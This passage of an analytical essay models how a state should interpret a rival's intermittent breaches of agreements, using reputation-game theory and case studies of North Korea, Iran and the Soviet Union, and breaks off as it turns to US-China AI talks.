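Interim relief should benefit both sides roughly equally, so that neither gains a bargaining advantage. In the original example, an interim limit worth 20 to the rival and nothing to the state would have the same effect as halving the rival's discount rate, and the state would now be the one to give in at the start 55 per cent of the time.

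The best interim limits therefore reduce a shared danger without giving either side much of what it wants from the final agreement. The two states might keep armed drones 50 kilometres from their border while they negotiate over the size of their fleets. This would make an accidental clash less likely, and both would still have a reason to finish the talks.

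## What if a party alternates between cooperation and defection?

Suppose the drone limit has been in force for twelve rounds, and the minister's monitors report that the rival broke it only in rounds 4, 9 and 12. An exploiter would have broken it every time, and a conditional cooperator whose partner complied would have kept it throughout. At least five explanations fit this record. The rival may be an opportunist that builds up trust and then exploits it. It may have been retaliating for something the minister's own state did. Its leaders may have changed, or power may have passed back and forth between factions. The monitors may have been wrong. Or the rival's goals may have stayed the same, but it stood to gain more than usual from a breach in those three rounds.

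| Explanation | Timing of breaches | Size of breaches | The rival's account | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a reputation | When trust is high or checks are weak | Large enough to be worth the lost trust | Excuses that inspection doesn't support | Limit what one breach can gain, keep long records, restore trust slowly |
| Retaliation | Soon after a breach by one's own side | In proportion to that breach | An open complaint about a specific act | Correct one's own conduct and propose that both resume together |
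| Change of leaders or faction | Around changes of office, then in runs | Often a whole policy | New leaders disown the agreement, or their successors disown the breach | Start again at lower stakes |
| Monitoring error | Unrelated to trust, stakes or politics | Often close to the limit of detection | A puzzled denial and an offer of inspection | Ask, and get an independent reading |
| Change in what a breach pays | During a war, crisis or technical breakthrough | Matched to the need | An emergency that outsiders can check | Raise the penalty or adjust the terms until the temptation passes |

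The entries come from reasoning about each explanation rather than from a study of real breaches, so they are better for ranking the explanations than for ruling any out.

### Telling the explanations apart

Monitoring error is the easiest explanation to check. If monitors give a false alarm in a tenth of compliant rounds, a rival that never cheats still has an 11 per cent chance of producing three or more alarms in twelve rounds. The minister would be unwise to infer the rival's character from three such reports alone.

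She should then list her own state's lapses. Suppose her forces exceeded the limit in rounds 3, 8 and 11, and each of the rival's three breaches came one round later. If the breaches had fallen at random among the twelve rounds, the chance of that exact match would be 1 in 220. That is strong evidence of retaliation, provided that her officials drew up the list before they looked at the rival's record, because someone who tries enough patterns will find one that fits. Retaliation may also have begun with an error, as in the tit-for-tat spirals described earlier, in which case both sides can honestly believe that the other started it.

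The rival can easily lie about why it broke a commitment, and an opportunist can time a breach to follow one of the state's lapses. The minister should give more weight to things the rival can't easily arrange, such as the date of an election, the known error rate of a sensor or an invasion by a third country. She can also test the rival by making sure her own side keeps all its commitments for several rounds. Breaches that were retaliation should then stop, and an opportunist can no longer pass its breaches off as retaliation.

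### Trust that a party builds up and spends

*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) shows how alternation can arise even when everyone understands the situation perfectly. In each round, households decide whether to produce something, then the government takes either a normal tax or everything. A trustworthy government always takes the normal tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. Between rounds, one type of government may replace the other without households noticing.

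Suppose a household gains 1 by producing if it pays the normal tax and loses 1 if the government confiscates its output. It will produce only if the chance of confiscation is at most half. When every household produces, the government gets 2 from the tax or 4 from confiscation. The government's discount factor is 0.9, and each type of government has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the other before each round. Phelan's formulas give the following pattern.

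| Kept promises since the last betrayal | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance of betrayal this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | 81% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 100% | 48% |
| 3 or more | 90% | 100% | 10% |

Straight after a betrayal, an opportunist chooses at random whether to betray again. If households expected it always to betray again, one round of normal taxation would convince them that the government was trustworthy. The opportunist would give up little by taxing normally, because few households would have produced anything to take. If they expected it always to behave well, they would trust it even after a betrayal, so it would lose nothing by betraying them. In this example, an opportunist confiscates with a probability of 56 per cent in the round after a betrayal, 68 per cent in the next round and 100 per cent once every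 household produces. A government that taxes normally at that point must have been trustworthy, so the remaining 10 per cent risk comes entirely from the chance that its type changes.

If types never changed, an opportunist this patient would never confiscate, because it would lose the households' trust for good. Phelan finds that even a tiny chance of change produces betrayals. The smaller the chance that an opportunist gives way to a trustworthy government, the longer trust takes to return. He thinks the pattern loosely fits countries that often break promises about money, debt or taxes but keep their policies stable for long periods in between. His equilibrium is the only one in which conduct depends solely on the government's current reputation, but there are others, including one where the government behaves well indefinitely after a period of distrust.

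Going by the model, the minister shouldn't expect to predict when the next breach will come, and she should be most cautious soon after a breach. A kept promise is most reassuring in a round when an opportunist would certainly have cheated. But if betrayal does lasting damage, she shouldn't create such a round just to test the other party.

Alternation can also occur when observers see only part of the record. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011), customers must pay to look up a firm's past conduct, so each looks back only a limited way. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the most thorough customer would find no breach, cheats the customers who trust it most and then begins again. In a 2014 model by Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, newcomers see only the last few rounds. Those who can still see a breach know that they face an opportunist, which may cheat them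 too. They trust it only a little at first, and more as the breach recedes, because it becomes more likely to behave well as it nears a clean record. Later arrivals lose out because they see no breach. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), such cycles stop after a finite time.

Governments forget too, for example when new officials read only the latest inspection reports. Suppose the minister's state fully trusts a rival that has kept the limit for the last four rounds. Otherwise it puts the rival on probation, during which compliance is worth x a round to the rival instead of 3. Ignoring discounting, an opportunist that breaches every fifth round gets 5 + 4x per cycle, compared with 15 for steady compliance, so it gains from breaching if x is more than 2.5. If the state looks back only one round, the opportunist can breach every second round, and gains from doing so if x is more than 1. The shorter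 the state's memory, the harsher probation must be to deter such cycles.

### Why reputations wear out, and why they can last

Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that if a party's type is fixed and others observe its conduct imperfectly, an opportunist eventually loses its reputation for being committed to good conduct. Mailath explains why. If customers stayed unsure forever whether a firm was committed to high effort, the reports they received would have to look the same for either type, so an opportunistic firm would have to work as hard as a committed one. But if customers expected high effort from either type, one bad report would hardly change their opinion, and the opportunist would gain by slackening occasionally. Its reports would then differ from a committed firm's, and customers would gradually learn which type it was.

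Detecting occasional cheating may take a very long time. If the rival secretly breaks the drone limit in one round out of ten, the alarm rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. A minister who began undecided would need about 80 rounds of reports before she could expect to be 95 per cent sure that the rival was cheating. At two rounds a year, that would take 40 years, which is longer than most ministers or agreements last.

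A reputation can last if a party's type may change, because observers then never become certain of it and each new report still matters. Phelan describes a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which capable firms can choose between high and low effort and incapable firms can only make low effort. Capable firms can't set themselves apart if types are permanent and customers respond only to current reputation. But reputation matters again if an incapable firm may replace a capable one at any time, and the capable firm then has to keep showing that it hasn't been replaced.

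Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson took this further in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (2012), which studies a patient party that faces a series of opponents who each play briefly, and that another type may replace without anyone noticing. If replacement is rare enough relative to the party's patience, the party can expect a payoff nearly as high as if it could commit to the best possible rule of conduct. This holds after any history that could have occurred, so a party with a bad record still has something to gain from repairing it. The result is most likely to apply when the parties interact very frequently, so it is less likely to apply to inspections held twice a year. It also concerns only the party's own payoff, and a party that values its reputation may still betray people, as Phelan's opportunist does.

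### How fast old evidence loses its value

Suppose the minister is certain that the rival is a conditional cooperator, but in each round a conditional cooperator has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an exploiter, and an exploiter has the same chance of becoming a conditional cooperator. If her confidence that the rival is a conditional cooperator is b and she receives no new evidence, her confidence next round should be 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b). It falls from 1 to 0.9 after one round, 0.82 after two and about 0.76 after three. The table shows this confidence when she starts out certain that the rival is a conditional cooperator and when she starts out certain that it is an exploiter.

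| Rounds without evidence | Was a cooperator, 10% chance of change | Was an exploiter, 10% chance of change | Was a cooperator, 1% chance of change | Was an exploiter, 1% chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 51% | 49% | 83% | 17% |

If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of changing each round, the minister can infer almost nothing about it now from what it was like ten rounds ago. If the chance is 1 per cent, she can still infer most of what she needs to know. So two advisers who agree on every fact in the record can disagree about what it implies if only one of them thinks the rival's politics are stable. When the state can see that the rival's leaders have changed, it should discount the old record then, instead of a little every round.

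Because the rival may change, the minister also has limited reason to trust its record. Even if its conduct last round proved it was a conditional cooperator, she can be only 90 per cent sure that it still is. If being betrayed gives her state a payoff of −20, cooperating yields an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7, less than the 1 from mutual defection. She could rely on the agreement only if the chance of the rival turning hostile were below 8.7 per cent a round, or if she could reduce the damage from a betrayal.

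Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same problem in analysing how the United States might reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. Even an adversary convinced that American leaders are restrained now will start a preventive war if the chance of their turning aggressive is greater than the harm it would suffer from that war divided by the harm from being attacked later. If the war would do a tenth as much harm as the later attack, a chance above 10 per cent is too high. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect American intentions to worsen as dominance comes within reach. A signal of present goodwill doesn't help much with this. Measures that make a later attack difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees, would address it more directly.

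The case for permanent punishment is weaker if the rival's intentions can change and betrayal does little harm. Suppose the rival breaks the limit and the state retaliates for two rounds, which is enough to deter a typical breach at a discount factor of 0.9. By the next round, there is a 24 per cent chance that the rival has become a conditional cooperator. If the state's payoff from being betrayed is 0 instead of −20, and it plans to defect permanently after another betrayal, trying cooperation again is worthwhile if that chance is above about 9 per cent. A state that never tried again would miss this opportunity, and a reformed rival government would have no reason to comply.

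But forgetting too quickly removes the reason to behave well. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a doctoral thesis, considers observers who are less likely to look at a past round the older it is. When their attention to the past fades faster than a certain rate, the observed party does whatever benefits it most at the moment. The minister can avoid this by updating her belief about the rival's intentions as soon as the evidence changes, while letting any penalty she announced in advance run its full course.

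Punishment can also target the leader who cheated. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in 2000 that a state should refuse to cooperate with that leader and restore relations when someone else takes over. This gives the public in the leader's country a reason to remove him, so leaders who are easy to remove have more reason to keep their word. The policy fails if the successor is a figurehead, or if the other country's voters approved of the breach.

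### When a breach pays more than usual

An opportunist can alternate without changing type or planning to. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a breach has a payoff of 5, and with a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of retaliation deter any breach with a payoff of up to 6.4. If a border crisis raises the payoff to 7, the rival breaks the limit, accepts its punishment and goes back to complying. Three rounds of retaliation would have prevented this breach, since they deter payoffs of up to 7.9. A state that sees such a crisis coming should announce the longer retaliation beforehand or make the breach less useful, for instance by moving its own forces out of range.

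It could also agree in advance to an escape clause, which lets either side suspend the limit openly if it compensates the other. The compensation has to be high enough to prevent routine use. The rival gains 2 by defecting instead of cooperating in ordinary times and 4 in the crisis, so compensation of 3 would confine suspensions to crises. An open suspension at least gives the other side time to prepare. But an escape clause is a poor solution if even one round without the limit could be disastrous.

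Phelan conjectures that if everyone could see the value of confiscation changing, trust would fall before any betrayal, for example when a government seemed to be approaching a fiscal crisis. Trust could fall in this way even if people's view of the government's character hadn't changed. If the minister tightens inspections during a crisis, she should explain this to the rival, who might otherwise take the change as an accusation.

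### Parties that are not single actors

In practice the rival is a government in which some people favour the limit and others want to break it, though the discussion so far has treated it as a single actor whose type may change. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader has to strike a deal abroad that enough people at home will accept. He distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which a leader can't get it approved or carried out. Threatening a leader who has lost control of the army may do little to prevent involuntary defection.

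Putnam's main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argued that foreign pressure worked because an outnumbered faction in each government already wanted the policy. He also recognised that pressure can backfire if the public resents it.

The switching model shows how much a faction's survival could matter. Suppose the factions for and against compliance each have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in any round when they govern, so each governs half the time in the long run. If a response halves the pro-compliance faction's risk, that faction will govern two-thirds of the time. Sanctions that let hard-liners blame foreigners for hardship might halve the hard-liners' risk instead, and the pro-compliance faction would then govern only a third of the time.

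Hard-liners may also violate an agreement to destroy it. Kydd and Barbara Walter argued in 2002 that extremists use violence during peace processes to make the other side doubt that moderate leaders can or will control them. Such attacks tend to come when a deal is close, which is also when an opportunist might defect and exploit the trust it has built. If the minister responds by cancelling the whole agreement, she gives the hard-liners what they wanted, but ignoring the breach removes the moderates' best argument for restraining them.

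Replacing the rival's leaders may eventually end the alternation, though not reliably. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who can replace politicians but see only imperfect signs of their effort. Some politicians always work hard, and others do so only to stay in office. If conditions can't keep the opportunists working hard all the time, voters always end up with a politician who does, and they keep him. If conditions can, voters may get steady effort from everyone, but they may also keep replacing politicians even when their records are good, and shirking then recurs. These results are relevant to a safety agreement only if the rival's voters want it kept.

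The strongest objection to backing a faction is that outsiders rarely know enough to do it well. They hear mostly from people who want something from them, and a moderate leader has reason to exaggerate the hard-liners' strength because doing so helps him resist concessions. Foreign support can also discredit those who receive it. Suppose the minister identifies the right faction 70 per cent of the time, and her support helps its recipient 70 per cent of the time and harms it otherwise. She then helps the right faction or harms the wrong one only 58 per cent of the time, which may not justify the resentment that meddling causes.

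She can reward what the moderates argue for without knowing who they are. If she releases the frozen funds monthly, as suggested earlier, whoever pressed for the drone withdrawal can show colleagues that it got money released. If the rival's air force is caught hiding drones, she can suspend joint exercises and sales of aircraft parts but leave food and medicine trade alone, so that the penalty falls mainly on the people responsible.

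## What happened with states that kept some agreements and broke others?

North Korea, Iran and the Soviet Union each kept some arms agreements with the United States and broke others. American officials had to judge whether a breach was retaliation, opportunism or the work of a faction, often with poor evidence and little time. The United States also dropped some of its own promises, so officials in those countries faced the same problem.

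### North Korea's frozen reactor

In 1994 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and began removing spent fuel that held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The United States nearly went to war in June to stop it, as Sigal recounts in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, stopped building two much larger reactors and let inspectors in. The United States promised fuel oil and progress towards normal relations, and South Korea and Japan agreed to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs.

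The freeze held for eight years, but neither side fully kept the agreement. The new power reactors fell years behind schedule, the oil often came late, and relations stayed far from normal. North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002 and cut off the oil in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting its plutonium programme. Pollack (2003) observes in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* that both countries had abandoned their commitments by the end of the year.

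The United States had good evidence of the purchases but didn't know whether a working enrichment plant existed. It knew much more about the plutonium, because inspectors were watching it. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point*, North Korea then had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium, though other estimates put its plutonium at enough for one or two bombs.

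Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin argue that Washington several times failed to weigh the technical risks of its political decisions. In 2002 it gave up a verified freeze on plutonium to punish an enrichment effort that was probably years from producing a bomb. It could have withheld some of the oil and kept the inspectors there. The Bush administration reasonably worried that rewarding a known cheat would invite more cheating, but ending the deal allowed North Korea to make plutonium immediately. The 1994 agreement still had one lasting benefit. Sigal and von Hippel (2023), reviewing *Hinge Points*, note that North Korea never resumed building the two larger reactors, which could have raised its plutonium output fiftyfold.

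### Blow for blow, 2005 to 2007

Six countries, including China, negotiated the next agreement. *Turnabout is Fair Play* (Sigal, 2007) is the main source for the sequence below.

| Date | United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Joins a statement promising phased, reciprocal steps, and announces the end of the consortium building the power reactors | Promises to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes |
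| Autumn 2005 | Insists that North Korea disarm first, while a Treasury investigation leads banks to freeze its accounts | Refuses to return to the talks |
| March–April 2006 | Doesn't take up a proposal for direct talks about the accounts | Warns that it can use the delay to build more weapons |
| July 2006 | Backs a UN resolution threatening sanctions | Tests seven missiles |
| October 2006 | Secures UN sanctions, then agrees to discuss the accounts | Tests a nuclear device, then agrees to return to the talks |
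| February 2007 | Promises to settle the banking dispute within 30 days and supply oil | Promises to shut down Yongbyon within 60 days |

The banking dispute lasted until late June, and North Korea shut the reactor in July. The Treasury had named the main bank, Banco Delta Asia in Macao, as a money-laundering concern four days before the September statement, although Sigal presents the bank measures as the work of American hardliners trying to wreck that statement. Sigal accepts that the Treasury was right to pursue the counterfeiting and other crimes it was investigating. So North Korea may have seen a deliberate betrayal when one American department was investigating crimes while another was negotiating.

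The sanctions didn't prevent the nuclear test, and the United States made a better offer after it. North Korea could reasonably have concluded that escalation worked. Sigal regards the offer as a sensible correction, but a government worried about extortion would have found the sequence alarming.

### Was North Korea retaliating or cheating?

Sigal thinks North Korea played tit-for-tat to try to end the hostility between it and the United States. He points out that it stopped extracting plutonium in 1991 and didn't start again until 2003. But President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the Agreed Framework while North Korea enriched uranium. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* disputes his account.

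Hidden breaches are the best evidence for Bush's reading. North Korea concealed its purchases of enrichment equipment. It also secretly helped Syria build a reactor suited to producing plutonium, which Israel bombed in September 2007. Retaliation can change the other side's conduct only if the other side notices it, so neither act was useful as a reply to an American move. Sigal answers that the early purchases were barely enough for a pilot programme, and that North Korea sought a full production capability only in 2001, after the Bush administration had refused talks. That may explain why the effort grew, but it doesn't explain why North Korea started it in secret.

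Hecker's explanation covers more of the record. He and Serbin argue that North Korea followed two tracks, seeking an accommodation with Washington while building weapons in case diplomacy failed. Either an opportunist or a conditional cooperator that doubted American promises might have kept such a hedge. But the theory fits almost anything North Korea did, since any restraint can count as diplomacy and any breach as hedging. Testing it would have required a long period in which the United States also kept its promises, and no such period occurred.

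On this evidence, North Korea's open moves between 2005 and 2007 fit retaliation fairly well, and its secret ones fit hedging or opportunism. Hecker and Serbin blame Washington in part, but they also say that North Korea sometimes accelerated its weapons work before diplomacy had enough time to succeed.

American intelligence was liable to overstate or understate North Korea's nuclear work. By 2007 officials were less confident than in 2002 that North Korea had a programme to enrich uranium on a large scale. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

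### Strategic patience and the summits

The 2007 deal collapsed in late 2008 in a dispute over how to verify North Korea's declaration of its past plutonium production. North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009, shortly after Barack Obama took office, and carried out a second nuclear test in May. Obama wanted to end what he called a cycle of "provocation, extortion and reward". His policy, known as strategic patience, relied on sanctions and diplomatic pressure until North Korea was ready to make serious concessions.

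Obama's policy made some sense as a defence against extortion, but North Korea used the time to build weapons. According to Hecker's figures, as Sigal and von Hippel report them, North Korea had carried out one nuclear test and perhaps had enough plutonium for about five weapons when Obama took office. When he left, it had carried out four more tests and had enough material for roughly 25. Nobody knows how many weapons it would have built if Washington had negotiated harder. The rocket launch and second test came so soon after Obama's inauguration that his policy can hardly have caused them.

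The main attempt at engagement was the Leap Day deal of 29 February 2012. North Korea agreed to halt nuclear production at Yongbyon, suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests and readmit inspectors in return for American food aid. The two governments announced the terms separately and never signed a common text. Sixteen days later, North Korea said it would launch a satellite. American officials said they had warned that any such launch would break the deal because the rocket would use missile technology, but North Korea's statement of the terms hadn't mentioned satellites. The launch went ahead in April and failed, and the United States abandoned the deal.

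Perhaps Kim Jong Un, who had been in power for only a few months, felt bound to carry out a launch planned for his grandfather's centenary. He may also have been testing how much Washington would tolerate. Hecker criticises Washington for giving up the promised halt at Yongbyon over a failed launch. A signed text that explicitly covered satellites would have made the breach easier to interpret, and separate penalties for missiles and nuclear production might have saved part of the deal.

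In 2017 North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb and a missile that could reach the United States. The following year Kim suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests before meeting President Donald Trump in Singapore, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close the main facilities at Yongbyon. Sigal and von Hippel say the Americans rejected a step-by-step exchange and returned to demanding complete disarmament first. American officials said Kim had wanted nearly all the important sanctions lifted for only part of his programme, and both accounts may be true. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests that May and long-range ones in 2022.

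### Iran after the American withdrawal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Nine months later, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still found Iran within the limits. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) put its enriched uranium at 163.8 kg, against a limit of 202.8 kg. Iran had enriched none of it above 3.67 per cent, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. Inspectors had access to every site they needed to visit. The IAEA was still investigating whether Iran had any undeclared material, and it later found uranium traces at undeclared places. Most of the traces seemed to date from work in the early 2000s or before.

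Iran began to break the limits exactly a year after the American withdrawal. In *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties*, its Supreme National Security Council (2019) renounced the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water, a material used in some reactors. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore the promised banking and oil benefits. Iran then took further steps, and in November it resumed enrichment at an underground site. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Iran said it could reverse all of these measures if the other parties returned to compliance.

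Retaliation fits Iran's breaches better than it fits North Korea's. Iran announced the breaches, tied them to a specific complaint, increased them gradually and said what would end them. But an opportunist would also have stopped complying once the benefits had gone, so Iran's conduct is weak evidence of what it would have done if the United States had stayed in the deal. In July 2019 the White House was demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether, according to The Iran Primer. The 2015 deal had permitted limited enrichment, so returning to it would not have met this demand, and Iran had little reason to expect sanctions relief if it complied again.

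Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. Talks with the Biden administration failed the following year, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw and Biden couldn't give one. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

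### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war immediately and settle the nuclear dispute within 60 days. The United States would lift its naval blockade and let Iran sell oil, and Iran would arrange safe passage for ships through the Strait of Hormuz.

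The clause on the strait appears to have undone the deal. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) explains that Iran thought the clause let it manage the traffic. The United States disagreed and set up a route along the coast of Oman, outside Iranian control. Iran fired on ships using it, and American airstrikes followed. In Washington's view, Iran had attacked shipping it had promised to protect, while Tehran thought the Americans had bypassed an arrangement they had agreed to. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each accused the other of violating the memorandum first. It also reports that Iran's spokesman promised "commitment for commitment", a phrase that appears in the 2005 statement with North Korea.

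The relief was quick and reversible, as earlier sections recommended. The Treasury revoked the oil waiver within three weeks, so the United States didn't lose much by offering it. But reversibility couldn't make up for a disagreement over what counted as a breach. Brett Erickson, an adviser whom Del Valle and Dymova quote in *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*, thought Washington also lost some of its leverage by revoking the waiver.

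In early November Trump told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks, as Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. On 1 December he said he was no longer seeking an agreement and wanted a long-term end to the war. Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* describes stalled talks, an American blockade and continuing clashes at sea.

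The IAEA says it doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran is believed to have about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran says inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends. Four governments, including the United States, replied that Iran can't suspend its inspection duties on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

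Iran would refuse inspections if it were hiding a weapons programme, but it might also refuse because it feared that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would have been in 2019, although the uranium is no less dangerous. Bombing did more physical damage to Iran's enrichment plants than the 2015 deal had, but it also ended the monitoring that other governments had used to track the uranium.

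### How Washington looks from Pyongyang and Tehran

The United States left both the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal within two years of the presidency passing to the other party. Bush also reversed himself, abandoning the Agreed Framework with North Korea in 2002 and making a new deal with it in 2007. A foreign official could explain this record by changes of leader, rival factions or American opportunism, and would find it as hard to choose among them as Americans did when explaining North Korea's behavior.

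Suppose every American presidential election has an even chance of bringing in someone who will withdraw from a deal. The deal then has a one in four chance of surviving the next two elections. The other side will want its rewards early and will prefer concessions it can undo, such as switching machines off instead of destroying them. Americans may reasonably see both preferences as signs of bad faith, even if the other side intends to comply.

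North Korea had less turnover among its officials. Hecker and Serbin note that some who took part in the Clinton-era negotiations were still in place about 25 years later, dealing with their fifth American president since the Agreed Framework.

### The Soviet radar and the missile treaty

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking spacecraft, and allowed a group of American congressmen to visit in 1987. In October 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar, which was begun before Gorbachev came to power, violated the treaty.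 The military had apparently wanted to close a gap in its warning system and had chosen a site that was cheaper than those the treaty allowed.

Some officials in the Reagan administration also claimed that Soviet underground nuclear tests had exceeded an agreed limit. According to Sigal and von Hippel, these accusations proved false after American and Soviet laboratories jointly calibrated the seismic signals from each other's test sites. Since the accusation about Krasnoyarsk was correct, an official would have misjudged Soviet compliance by either believing every accusation or dismissing them all.

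The Reagan administration called the radar a violation but still signed a separate treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). It said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to remove it.

In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, but offered to negotiate limits on such missiles. When the first ones arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF negotiations. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

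Each country's inspectors checked the other's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to declared sites at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other country. This made cheating harder and let both governments see much of the same evidence, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding. The Americans had long demanded intrusive inspections, but they narrowed their proposals once the Soviets accepted them, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American plants. Reluctance to admit inspectors is therefore imperfect evidence that a state intends to cheat.

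### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing specific in return, much as Osgood had recommended. The cuts were better evidence of his intentions than a speech about peace because they would make a surprise attack on Western Europe harder. The Soviet Union could take this risk because it would keep its nuclear weapons and a large advantage in tanks. Kydd uses Gorbachev's concessions as an example of reassurance through costly signals.

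Western beliefs about Soviet intentions changed unevenly. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Moscow in May 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era. George H. W. Bush's advisers were more suspicious and spent the early months of 1989 reviewing policy. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. These doubts were harder to maintain by the end of the year, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Moscow had let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe without sending in its army. A Soviet leader who merely wanted a pause in the competition would probably not have given up so much.

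A change of leaders explains this history best. The Soviet Union had faced Western military pressure under Gorbachev's predecessors and responded to the 1983 missile deployments by leaving the talks. Pressure may still have mattered, because it added to the economic strain Gorbachev wanted to relieve and the deployed missiles gave the West something to trade. Reagan had also softened his tone in early 1984, before Gorbachev took power.

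But throughout these years, the Soviet Union under Gorbachev also ran a large secret biological weapons programme in violation of a 1972 treaty. Western governments learned how large it was from a scientist who defected in 1989. They raised it privately while continuing to negotiate on nuclear arms. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992. INF inspectors could not have found it because they had no right to visit biological laboratories, so good conduct under the INF Treaty was weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons.

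The INF treaty lasted 31 years, whereas the United States left the Agreed Framework after eight years and the Iran deal after less than three. The US Senate had approved the INF treaty by 93 votes to 5 but never voted on ratifying the other two. Despite ratification, the United States withdrew from the INF treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. On-site inspections had ended in 2001.

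### How far three cases can be trusted

These cases are famous because agreements failed or hostility ended dramatically. Agreements that both sides kept get less attention, and some cheating may never be discovered. So the cases can't show how often a state that breaks one agreement will keep the next. Even if the same policy had succeeded in all three, that would be weak evidence, because a policy that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

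The evidence about motives is also uneven. Historians can read many Soviet documents, but North Korea's archives remain closed. Hecker saw more of Yongbyon than almost any other outsider, but only what his hosts chose to show him. He and Sigal both favoured negotiation, so Sigal's joint review of Hecker's book is not an independent check on its conclusions.

A few cases are enough to disprove some general rules. The Soviet Union carried out the INF treaty's missile cuts while breaking other treaties, so a breach in one field doesn't mean every agreement is worthless. North Korea tested a bomb under sanctions and launched a rocket soon after it was promised food, so neither pressure nor engagement reliably leads to restraint.

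It is much harder to say whether a different American choice in 2002 would have kept North Korea from getting the bomb. Hecker makes a good case that preserving the freeze would have slowed North Korea down. But North Korea already had a second route to a bomb and might have kept pursuing it in secret even if the United States had fully kept its side of the agreement.

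## How does this apply to the United States and China on AI?

No inspectors check the promises about AI that the United States and China made in 2026, whereas inspectors could count the missiles and centrifuges that the Soviet Union and Iran had promised to limit. The two governments agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same months, both tightened controls on exports of advanced technology.

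### Talks and controls in 2026

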